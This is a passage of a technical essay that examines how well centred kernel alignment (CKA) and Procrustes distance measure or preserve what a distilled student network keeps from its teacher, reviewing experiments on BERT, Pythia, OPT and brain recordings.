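In the example with 256 vectors, almost the entire numerator came from the diagonals, which compare each input with itself. Debiased CKA removes these diagonal terms. Kornblith and colleagues adopted debiased CKA in an updated version of their paper, using an estimator from earlier statistical work. Murphy and colleagues describe the steps.

First, we set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero. Ordinary centring would put nonzero values back on the diagonal, so we need a modified version. For every cell with $i\ne j$, we compute

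$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell}K_{i\ell}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell}K_{\ell j}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{\ell,m}K_{\ell m}$$

and leave the diagonal at zero. After doing the same for $L$, we take the cosine between the two tables as before. The products of unrelated cells average out to about zero, and so does the score. It can even be slightly negative, since debiased CKA runs from −1 to 1.

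In Murphy and colleagues' tests, debiased CKA stayed near zero for random matrices of every width and for shuffled brain recordings. It was small but positive for the correctly matched fMRI data, and it reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. It showed no similarity for MEG. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) similarly reports that adding noise to averaged token representations, or shuffling the data to break the correspondence, raised plain CKA but not debiased CKA.

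Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling the rows of one representation 200 times and recomputing the score each time. They take roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as the new zero, and rescale higher scores so that a perfect match still scores 1. If that threshold is 0.73, an observed CKA of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.63. For CKA, the results closely match those of the existing debiasing formulas, and the method also works for other measures and for the maximum score over many layers.

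Debiased CKA still has some bias, because no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, although one does exist for its numerator (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance*). The debiased score can also be too low. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual version can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations if we observe only a sample of the neurons and a sample of the inputs. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but matters less for distillation, where researchers can usually read every neuron in both layers.

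Debiasing doesn't change the squared weighting of the variances. As the number of inputs grows, plain and debiased CKA approach the same value, and the ceiling derived above still applies to it. The best ten-dimensional student of the $1/i$ teacher therefore still scores 0.97.

With few inputs, debiasing can make the lost dimensions even harder to detect. If the data are normally distributed, we calculate that this student scores about 0.95 on 256 inputs with plain CKA and 0.97 with debiased CKA. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is the squared length of a row of the activation matrix, and every component contributes to it in proportion to its variance, not its squared variance. The teacher's many small components therefore count for more on the diagonal than elsewhere in the Gram matrix, and debiasing removes the diagonal.

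### What a narrow student may lose

The ceilings count principal components, but a model in superposition has more features than dimensions, so a student that loses 900 dimensions could lose many thousands of features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tried to estimate how many. Their minimum-width theorem states that a student with $d_S$ dimensions can represent at most $d_S\cdot g(\alpha)$ of the teacher's features, where

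$$g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here α is the sparsity, the fraction of the time a typical feature is inactive. Features that are rarely active together interfere less, so more of them can share a dimension. The formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

The theorem assumes that the teacher's features are sparse, that the student gives its capacity to the most important features first, and that the width of the student's hidden layer is the main limit on what it can pass on. Under these assumptions, the features that don't fit are permanently lost, and their total importance sets a minimum for the distillation loss.

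Sarkar and Deka applied the formula to Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At layer 12 they found 28,665 features in use, which were inactive about 99.2% of the time on average. At that level of sparsity, the formula allows about 27 features per dimension. A student with 128 dimensions would have room for 3,446 of the features and would lose the other 25,219, or 88%.

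The formula is at best a rough guide to capacity. It puts the width needed for all 28,665 features at 1,065, which is more than the teacher's 1,024 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka take this as a sign that the teacher is in superposition, but the formula already allows for superposition, so either the limit isn't strict or the teacher doesn't faithfully represent all the features the autoencoder found. The formula also fails for features that are always active. Sarkar and Deka state that $g(0)=1$, or one feature per dimension, but the expression grows without bound as α approaches 0.

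The estimate is also sensitive to the measured sparsity. For layer 8, the paper gives the average number of active features as about 7,400 in one place and 234.9 in another. The published minimum width of 1,147 is based on the smaller number, and using the larger one would raise it to about 10,600. The predictions for the students use layer 12, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them directly.

To test the theorem, Sarkar and Deka distilled Pythia-410M into five students with 128 to 1,024 dimensions and the same number of layers as the teacher. The remaining loss per token fell steadily with width, from 1.32 for the narrowest student to 0.59 for the widest. The theorem predicts this order, but so would most accounts of distillation. To match the actual values, Sarkar and Deka had to multiply the predicted losses by a fitted factor of about 9 and add a baseline of about 0.6. The resulting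 fit has an $R^2$ of 0.993, but it uses only five points. Training the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps reduced its loss by 2.8%, so it had not quite reached its minimum.

The paper also tested the formula on small artificial networks with known features. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93. The size of the errors is unclear because the paper reports a "MAPE" of 93.9% as a measure of accuracy. MAPE normally means mean absolute percentage error, and an error of 93.9% would be very poor.

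Linear probes on the Pythia students found almost no loss. Sarkar and Deka trained probes for six properties of a text on layer 12 of the teacher and of three students:

| Property | Teacher | Student with 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
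| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

The accuracies changed by 1.27 percentage points on average, and the rises and falls almost cancelled out. Each probe had about 800 test examples, so a difference of one or two points could often be due to chance.

Sarkar and Deka suggest that the contrast arises because the probed properties are broad. Hundreds of features would contribute to something like "is French", and enough of them survive for a probe to work. The lost features would be much more specific, each with little effect on the loss. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The formula predicts 25,219 lost features, but they didn't check whether any particular one was missing from the student. We would expect the same probe results if the student had kept far more features than the formula allows. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that their probes are coarse and propose testing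 individual features next.

If the formula is roughly right, CKA would be a poor way to detect the loss. Sarkar and Deka rank features by their mean squared activation, so they expect a narrow student to drop the features that contribute least to the variance. About 20 features have mean squared activations many orders of magnitude larger than those of thousands of others. A student that kept these large features in their original arrangement could therefore have a CKA close to 1 with its teacher. Sarkar and Deka did not compute CKA for any of their students, so we don't know whether this happened in Pythia-410M.

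## Experiments in which information is lost while CKA stays high

The calculations so far show that CKA can stay high while a student loses information. Three research teams have looked for this effect in experiments. One deleted components from a language model, another fitted random data to brain recordings, and the third trained an artificial student on an artificial teacher.

### Deleting small components from BERT

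In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) studied BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. They deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes on what remained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

Deleting the smallest components leaves the representation that reaches the CKA ceiling, so the experiment measures the highest CKA that a narrow student of a real model could achieve.

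For each measure, Ding and colleagues computed the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They called a deletion detectable with that measure if it moved the representation further than this from the original. The table shows the results for the last layer.

| Measure | Share deleted before the loss is detectable | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
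| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

With all 768 components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only 23 components removes more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, yet by CKA those 23 are about as similar to BERT's full last layer as a second complete BERT is.

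This yardstick is relative, so CKA may have been well below 1 when it missed the deletion. If two seeds had a CKA of 0.8, a deletion would go undetected until the score fell below 0.8. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, detected the deletion first, but it was also sensitive to differences between seeds. It placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA correctly found the two seventh layers more alike than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single network. Procrustes could only make this distinction for layers four or five apart. Some of what CKA ignores is variation between seeds that has little effect on what the network does.

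### Ranking representations by what a probe can read

Ding and colleagues then replaced the yardstick with a correlation. They took ten copies of BERT from different seeds and made 14 versions of each, with between 0 and 767 components deleted. The version with the best probe accuracy served as the reference. A good measure should place the other 139 further away the more their accuracy differs from the reference. They used the same method for other kinds of variation, with these rank correlations for language models:

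| What varies | What it should predict | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and layer depth | Question-answering probe | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
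| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

Within a single network, every further deletion lowers CKA, just as it lowers the other two scores. CKA still comes last in the deletion test, probably because the test mixes ten networks. Most deletions change CKA so little that the differences between seeds hide them, so a nearly intact BERT from another seed can rank below a badly damaged copy of the reference. The same could happen when comparing students that started from different random weights.

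CKA is slightly ahead in both layer-depth tests, but it averages 0.557 over all the language tests, compared with 0.580 for Procrustes and 0.544 for PWCCA. CKA and Procrustes are about equal in the tests on image networks.

CKA does worse in the last layer than these averages suggest. The fourth row of the table covers 100 copies of BERT that differ only in fine-tuning seed. They perform similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. In layers 6 and 7, CKA predicts these differences slightly better than the other two measures. In the last layer, its correlation falls to 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA.

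Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a few kinds of variation in small models. None of the networks is a distilled student.

### What later benchmarks add

CKA did better in a larger comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which ran six tests on 24 similarity measures, using networks for text, images and graphs. The language models were BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and the more recent SmolLM2-1.7B. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half but did not lead.

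None of the six tests deletes components. Two check whether a measure predicts differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained in different ways, for instance on correct or random labels, and the last checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones. Training produces these differences, and they may well involve the large components, so CKA can lead in language and still do poorly in the deletion test. A distilled student is a mixed case, because training shapes it but its width forces it to drop some information.

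Even the leading measure was unreliable. In the results for BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.59 out of 1 at separating models by how random their training labels were. Procrustes scored 0.49 when Klabunde and colleagues rescaled the representations to the same norm, and 0.86 when they kept the original scale. In this case, the overall size of the activations evidently carried information that CKA discards by design.

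*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, a 2025 study of models that process recorded speech, reports that CKA often shows a different trend across layers from CCA, and suggests that the low sensitivity Ding's team found in CKA could be the reason. But Procrustes also had problems in this study. When layers were compared with the meanings of words, Procrustes scores were near zero for every layer and occasionally negative. The score was 1 minus half the Procrustes distance. If that distance is the squared one between centred representations of norm 1, as in Ding's paper, the score equals NBS, which can't be negative. Negative values would then indicate numerical error, whatever the representations are like.

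### Evidence from newer language models

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a deletion test on a larger language model. It compares CKA across the layers of Llama 2's chat versions with how well the leading principal components persist from layer to layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 dimensions, CKA dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12 and stayed high elsewhere. The persistence of the top three components followed the same pattern, but that of the top ten did not. On one dataset, the top four components matched CKA best, with a correlation of 0.79.

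The study didn't measure what was lost in the other 4,000 or so dimensions, but it suggests that BERT isn't the only model in which a few components dominate. In Usama and Chang's system-prompt experiment, too, probes detected changes that barely affected CKA.

Some researchers now correct for the dominant directions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model's activations on clean and altered text, after removing the five neurons with the highest variance from both sets.

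We can estimate how much this helps with the teacher whose $i$-th component has variance $1/i$. Suppose each of its five largest components lies on a single neuron. The best ten-dimensional student has a CKA of 0.97 with the full teacher, but only 0.69 once we remove those five neurons and the student's copies of them. A student with 100 dimensions still scores 0.97 after the removal, although it lacks 900 components that hold 31% of the teacher's original variance. Removing the largest components makes CKA more sensitive to the next largest, but losing the smallest ones still barely lowers it.

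### Fitting random data to brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity score against a recording of brain activity, stopping when the score was near 1. During this process, they tested whether a classifier could decode the experimental task from the artificial data as accurately as from the recording.

In one of the five datasets, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. The recording came from the frontal eye field, a brain region that helps to control gaze. A classifier could tell from the recording which judgement the monkey had to make. The classifier never did as well on the data optimised for CKA, even when CKA was close to 1. Linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation had the same problem.

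A toy example from Cloos and colleagues shows how this happens. When the reference data had two components of equal variance, the artificial data acquired both at about the same time under every measure. As they shrank one component, data optimised for CKA acquired it later and later, at scores closer and closer to 1, while data optimised for Procrustes still acquired it early. The real recordings showed the same pattern.

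They then replaced the recordings with random normal data that had the same spectrum, and the components appeared at nearly the same scores. This suggests that the order of learning depends mainly on the spectrum and hardly at all on anything specific to brains. We should expect a similar order if we train a student's activations directly on CKA and the teacher has a similar spectrum.

No single threshold for a good score applied across datasets and measures. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which decoding had recovered most of its accuracy. For Procrustes, converted to an angle and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this score was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another, equivalent to an NBS of 0.71 and 0.95. Within a single dataset, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

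The decoding failure shows that the task was harder to decode from the artificial data, but does not establish that the information was absent. The frontal eye field data contain 42 experimental conditions at 11 time points, described by 278 components. The team trained a separate classifier for each time point and held out a fifth of the conditions, which left about 34 training examples in 278 dimensions. A classifier with so few examples can miss information that is present but small.

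Some artificial datasets even gave better decoding than the recordings they imitated. The team suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the small components of the recordings didn't produce the same improvement. They also acknowledged that their results depend on the optimisation method as well as the measures, since a different method might have found the small components earlier.

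### When a high CKA guarantees a high Procrustes score

In another experiment, Cloos and colleagues chose pairs of target values for CKA and Procrustes and searched for artificial data that met both. For the frontal eye field recording, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a much lower Procrustes score.

The theorem by Yamins and Nayebi seems to contradict this, because it derives a high Procrustes similarity from a high CKA. The two results agree once we look at how high CKA has to be. Let $K$ be the teacher's centred Gram matrix and $L$ the student's, after rescaling the student so that both have the same norm. The proof has three steps. The squared error after the best rotation is at most the nuclear norm of $K-L$. That nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt q$ times the Frobenius norm, where $q$ is the rank of $K-L$. And the Frobenius norm is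 $\|K\|\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$. If we divide by the teacher's total variance, we get

$$\text{share of variance not reproduced}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,q\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{r}}$$

where $r$ is the teacher's participation ratio.

The bound depends on the rank $q$ because a mismatch with a given Frobenius norm can correspond to far more lost variance when it is spread over many directions. In the earlier example with 100 groups, $q$ is 100, $r$ is 3.9 and CKA is 0.995, so the student can miss at most 50.1% of the teacher's variance under the theorem. It misses 49.7%. To guarantee a loss below 10% with the same $q$ and $r$, CKA would have to be at least 0.9998.

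Yamins and Nayebi also give a version in which the error shrinks faster as CKA approaches 1, but it requires the representations to keep a fixed rank and have no nonzero variance below some minimum. This version is of little use for a student that has dropped components, because the student's rank is lower than the teacher's and CKA can't approach 1 while the dropped variances stay above that minimum.

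A high Procrustes score does not always imply a high CKA either. Suppose the teacher has 1,000 components of equal variance, and the student copies all of them and adds one new direction that increases its total variance by 10%. Their NBS is 0.95, but their CKA is only 0.30. The pattern in the frontal eye field data is therefore not a general rule.

We can derive a condition that makes it hold. Centre both representations and scale them to a norm of 1, and let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between them. If $\lambda_1$ is the share of the teacher's variance in its largest component, then

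$$\mathrm{CKA}\ge\sqrt{1-\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\sqrt r\,\big(2\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,P+P^2\big)$$

provided that δ is below 1. Take a teacher with half of its variance in one component and the rest spread equally over three others. Its participation ratio is 3, and an NBS of 0.99 then guarantees a CKA of at least 0.92. For the teacher with 1,000 equal components, the same NBS guarantees a CKA of only 0.40.

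Harvey and colleagues describe their theorem as formalising what Cloos's team observed. The theorem limits the absolute difference between the two models' readouts, and it also holds in the example with 1,000 components. But CKA divides by the norms of the Gram matrices, which are small when variance is spread evenly, so a small absolute difference can be large in relative terms.

Neither the CKA score nor the Procrustes score sets a useful lower limit on the other unless we know something about the spectrum. Procrustes is the stricter test when a few components dominate the representations.

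### An artificial teacher and student

Of the three experiments, only the one by Bhattarai and colleagues was designed with distillation in mind. Their teacher consists of the 22,026 nearly orthogonal unit vectors described earlier, with every coordinate set at random to $\pm 1/\sqrt{1000}$. The student starts as a random projection of these vectors into 500 dimensions.

The researchers then adjusted the student's vectors directly, without a neural network, in batches of 256. They tried four losses: CKA, Procrustes, the Gram matrix distance and the error of a linear projection. Each run went through the data seven times, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

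To measure success, they counted nearly orthogonal vectors in the student. They linked any two vectors whose inner product exceeded 0.2, then used a standard algorithm to find a large set with no linked pairs. The count is an estimate because finding the largest such set would take too much computation.

Procrustes and the Gram matrix distance gave the highest counts, and Procrustes was steadier. Under the CKA loss, the count fell considerably even though the CKA distance came close to zero. The projection loss did poorly and fluctuated a lot. Bhattarai and colleagues conclude that CKA and linear projection fail to preserve the teacher's geometry.

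The count is a poor measure of that because it involves no comparison between the student and the teacher. If we shuffled all the student's vectors so that none corresponded to the right teacher vector, the count would stay the same. The table shows our estimates for three untrained students.

| Student in 500 dimensions | CKA on a batch of 256 | CKA on all 22,026 vectors | Nearly orthogonal vectors |
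|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of length 1, unrelated to the teacher | 0.73 | 0.03 | about 21,000 |
| The same random vectors, 20% longer | 0.73 | 0.03 | about 3,000 |
| The teacher multiplied by a random matrix | 0.84 | 0.59 | about 10,000 |

The unrelated student gets almost the highest possible count. The third student retains a good deal of the teacher's geometry, yet its count is only half as high. (We assume a matrix of independent, normally distributed entries that preserves lengths on average. Other random projections would give different counts.)

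In a second version of the experiment, Bhattarai and colleagues did start from unrelated random vectors. They note that the results for Procrustes and the Gram matrix distance tapered off as training went on, probably because random vectors are nearly orthogonal from the start. They treat this as a limit on how much training can improve the count, but it is also a reason to doubt that the count measures what the student has learned.

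The second row of the table suggests that the result under CKA may also be poor because the student's vectors grew longer. The cut-off of 0.2 applies to inner products, which grow with the vectors' lengths even if every angle stays the same. If all vectors become 20% longer, their inner products grow by 44%, and a typical random vector goes from almost no links to about 20. Procrustes and the Gram matrix distance penalise this growth because the teacher's vectors have length 1. CKA doesn't change when all vectors are scaled equally, so its gradient is perpendicular to the student's matrix and, by Pythagoras' theorem, every plain gradient step makes the matrix larger.

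The experiment used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. One step can change a coordinate by about 0.01, and a typical coordinate is 0.045, so growth of 20% is quite possible. The description of the experiment doesn't mention rescaling the student's vectors before the count. If they weren't rescaled, some or all of the fall could come from a change in their length, which the student's later layers could easily undo.

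Separately, the small batches inflate CKA. The teacher's variance is spread almost evenly over its 1,000 dimensions, so we calculate that no student with 500 dimensions can have a CKA above about 0.82 on the full set. The CKA distance is therefore at least about 0.18 there and can approach zero only within batches. Even an unrelated student has a CKA of 0.73 on a batch of 256 (see the table). *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which examines CKA as a way to trace where a language model came from, likewise finds high scores between unrelated random representations when there are few samples and many dimensions. Debiased CKA removes most of that similarity. In our example, debiasing would lower the batch score to about 0 for the unrelated student and 0.58 for the third student, close to their scores on the full set.

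Regardless of the count, students trained with Procrustes or the Gram matrix distance also reached a CKA distance close to zero. If their geometry did differ from that of students trained with CKA, the difference was barely visible in the batch scores. A fairer repeat of the experiment would rescale the vectors to length 1 and compare the student's inner products with the teacher's on pairs that had not shared a training batch.

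## CKA as a training objective for distilled models

In the synthetic experiment, CKA was the only loss. Engineers normally add it to losses on the student's answers, in a form such as

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+a\,\mathcal L_{\text{outputs}}+b\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

The first two terms are the standard distillation penalties. The third compares a hidden layer of the student with one from the frozen teacher on the current batch. The weights $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms, and some methods leave out one of the first two.

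CKA is attractive mainly because it can compare teacher and student layers of different widths without a trained map between them. Such a map from 512 to 1,024 dimensions needs 524,288 weights for every matched pair of layers, and engineers discard it after training. The survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes losses that compare the arrangement of examples as relational, and as especially useful when the two architectures differ substantially.

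The drawback of a CKA loss is that it depends on the batch. With only two inputs, CKA is always 1 and the loss's gradient is zero, because after centring the two points lie opposite each other and every network has the same Gram matrix up to scale.

### From image classifiers to language models

In *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)* (2022), Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa trained student image classifiers on an equally weighted sum of the label loss and 1 − CKA, without also matching the teacher's outputs. Earlier relational losses penalised the Euclidean distance between the teacher's and student's similarity matrices, which forced the student to copy the scale of the teacher's features. Saha and colleagues argued that scale doesn't affect how well a network separates classes, so a small student shouldn't have to match the teacher's.

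On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student reached 77.98% accuracy without distillation, 79.35% with CKA and a ResNet-34 teacher, and at most 78.94% with three older relational losses. On ImageNet, CKA raised accuracy by only about half a point, from 69.77% to 70.32%. CKA beat the older losses for all 24 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, but each result comes from a single random seed. Leaving out the centring step usually lowered accuracy a little. In the worst case, with a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, the student's accuracy fell to 67.82%, which is lower than without distillation.

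Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, applied CKA to the outputs as well as the hidden features. They also tried to explain why it works, by showing that raising CKA lowers an upper limit on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Their formula can't be right as published, since it gives a perfect match a CKA of 2. For $N$ inputs and Gram matrices scaled to norm 1, the correct version is

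$$\mathrm{CKA}=1-\frac{N^2}{2}\,\times\,\text{mean of }(K_{ij}-L_{ij})^2$$

The explanation still fails after the correction. The discrepancy in their theorem is the squared difference between the average entries of the two Gram matrices. Centring makes both averages zero, so the discrepancy is already zero and raising CKA cannot reduce it.

When Zhou and colleagues used CKA on the hidden features only, the student beat plain output matching for all nine teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100, by between 0.6 and 1.6 points. For every pair, though, at least one other feature-matching method did better than CKA. For object detection, where each processor may hold only two or four images, they cut the feature maps into patches and compared the patches, which avoids the problem with tiny batches.

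*Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) uses CKA to train language models much narrower than their teachers. Dasgupta and Cohn chose the loss 1 − √CKA as a substitute for CCA that takes less compute, because CKA would be proportional to a squared CCA score if all variances were equal. In real networks the variances are far from equal, so the loss still gives more weight to high-variance components. To avoid relying on one small batch, they summed the covariance matrices of several batches before computing the score.

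The table compares three versions of the training that differ only in the hidden-layer loss. The scores measure overlap with human-written summaries (ROUGE-2) and translations (BLEU).

| Task | Student's parameters | No hidden-layer loss | Linear projection | CKA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (XSum) | 80 million | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Summarising news (XSum) | 239 million | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
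| English to Romanian | 122 million | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| English to Romanian | 300 million | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

CKA helped most where the student was smallest, and the linear projection hurt performance there. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the scale of their losses. Dasgupta and Cohn added all the loss terms without weights, and the projection's squared error grows with the size of the activations, while their CKA loss can't exceed 1. The projection loss didn't converge for the smallest translation student.

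Their paper wrongly states that layer normalisation has usually already centred the hidden states on the batch mean. Layer normalisation subtracts each row's mean across neurons, whereas CKA requires subtracting each neuron's mean across rows. This is a reason for caution about the code, because an implementation that skipped centring on this basis would train on the uncentred score, which a shared offset can dominate.

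By 2026, distillation methods were using CKA as one component among several. *Deep Reprogramming Distillation for Medical Foundation Models* combines it with a trained three-layer network that converts the teacher's features to the student's format, so avoiding a learned projection isn't the reason for using CKA there. In *MIPIC*, Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026) use CKA to distil a text model into itself. They want the first few coordinates of each representation to work on their own, so that users can drop the rest to save memory, and a CKA loss makes the shortened representation resemble the full one.

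### Procrustes against CKA on BERT

Bhattarai and colleagues proposed replacing CKA with the Procrustes distance and tested this on three language tasks. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing gives about 0. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy), and MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same (F1, which combines precision and recall). The teacher was BERT-large and the student a BERT-base with half of its layers removed. These are the results with the loss on all layers:

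| Method | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKD | not given | 65.9 | 86.2 |
| DistilBERT | 51.3 | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| MiniLMv2 | 48.6 | 69.2 | 88.9 |
| Linear projection | 46.5 | 61.0 | 87.0 |
| CKA | 50.2 | 63.0 | 87.8 |
| Procrustes | 56.0 | 68.2 | 88.9 |

Procrustes beats CKA by 5.8, 5.2 and 1.1 points, although MiniLMv2, which matches relations inside the attention mechanism, is ahead on RTE. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the CKA and linear-projection rows are identical to results that Dasgupta and Cohn published for a different student with a different teacher. Their student had 512 dimensions, started from random weights and learned from BERT-base. The Procrustes student started from BERT-base's pretrained weights and learned from the larger BERT-large. BERT-base, the CKA student's teacher, scored 52.1, 66.4 and 88.9 in Dasgupta and Cohn's tests, and the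 Procrustes student equalled or beat it on every task.

The size of the Procrustes student is also unclear. Removing half of BERT-base's 12 layers leaves six, but Bhattarai and colleagues call layer 6 the student's middle layer and match student layer $n$ with layer $2n$ of the 24-layer teacher. Both details suggest that the student had 12 layers.

Their single-layer experiment is much more useful because they trained all the students themselves. It matches layer 12 of the teacher with layer 6 of the student. For MRPC, the table gives accuracy and then F1.

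| Losses | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.02 | 61.73 | 81.6 / 87.7 |
| Labels and outputs | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 / 86.6 |
| CKA, outputs and labels | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 / 84.6 |
| Procrustes, outputs and labels | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 / 88.7 |
| CKA and outputs | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 / 87.3 |
| Procrustes and outputs | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 / 85.9 |
| CKA only | 10.66 | 47.29 | 68.3 / 81.2 |
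| Procrustes only | 11.94 | 56.31 | 68.3 / 81.2 |

Procrustes outperforms CKA on every task when training uses all three losses, but CKA does better on every task when the label loss is removed. If Procrustes does better because it preserves more of the teacher's geometry, it's hard to see why removing the label loss should reverse the advantage.

Some of the gaps are also very small. On RTE, accuracies of 65.70% and 64.62% match 182 and 179 correct answers on the 277 validation examples, a difference of three. Bhattarai and colleagues describe the advantage of Procrustes as statistically significant on all three tasks, but the tests they describe compare each distilled model with the fine-tuned baseline. A direct comparison of the two students on RTE could not have been significant, because even if they had disagreed on only three examples, the exact version of the test would give a p-value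 of 0.25.

### Almost no difference on OPT

In the second comparison, Bhattarai and colleagues distilled OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, into OPT-1.3B. They matched only the last layers and used the label loss without output matching. They scored the answers to three sets of instructions with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Super-Natural Instructions |
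|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-KD (outputs) | 10.81 | 15.05 | 7.33 |
| MiniLLM (outputs) | 10.83 | 15.50 | 7.34 |
| CKA | 11.00 | 17.57 | 8.30 |
| Gram matrix distance | 11.07 | 17.60 | 8.31 |
| Procrustes | 11.11 | 17.59 | 8.33 |

Procrustes leads CKA by 0.11, 0.02 and 0.03 points. The paper's main reported gain, about 2 points over output-based methods, holds on Unnatural Instructions, but CKA achieves nearly all of it. The table doesn't include a student trained on labels alone, so we can't tell how much any of the three representation losses contributed.

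The reported standard deviations are at most 0.002, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the deviation of 0.001 for both Procrustes and CKA on Unnatural Instructions is 0.1 points, five times the gap between their scores. The five random seeds also seem to have varied only the sampling of answers, so the deviations probably leave out variation between training runs.

### What the better scores could mean

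Students trained with the Procrustes loss got better task scores, which fits the idea that Procrustes preserves more geometry than CKA. But this is a guess, because Bhattarai and colleagues didn't measure the geometry of any trained BERT or OPT student. The two losses also differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

One difference is the strength of the training signal for small components. Suppose the teacher's coordinates along some component have size $t$, and the student's matching coordinates have size $s$, still much smaller than $t$. If the student grows that component slightly, the losses fall at these rates:

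$$\text{squared Procrustes: }\;2\,(t-s),\qquad 1-\mathrm{CKA}\text{: about }\;\frac{2\,t^2 s}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

We average the Procrustes loss and both Gram matrices over the inputs. For example, suppose the teacher has a large component of size 1 and a small one of size 0.1, and the student has learned the large one exactly but only a tenth of the small one. The rate is 0.18 for Procrustes and 0.0002 for CKA, about 900 times smaller. When the student lacks the small component entirely ($s=0$), CKA gives no gradient for it. This explains why Cloos and colleagues saw small components appear so late when they optimised random data for CKA, and it is the best argument for expecting Procrustes to preserve more.

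The other differences have little to do with which components survive. The Procrustes distance penalises a student whose activations are larger or smaller than the teacher's. It also penalises a student with a different offset, unless the code centres the activations first. The paper doesn't specify whether the code centred or rescaled the hidden states of BERT and OPT.

The losses also have different natural sizes, and the weighting used on BERT makes this hard to correct. The training objective multiplies the representation loss by α and the output loss by 1 − α. Bhattarai and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.2 but don't report which they chose. At the same α, a representation loss that is naturally ten times larger has ten times the influence, and even the smallest nonzero weight, 0.2, may be too large for it. A fairer experiment would tune an independent weight for each loss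 and compare the students' representations as well as their answers.

### When representation matching is the only loss

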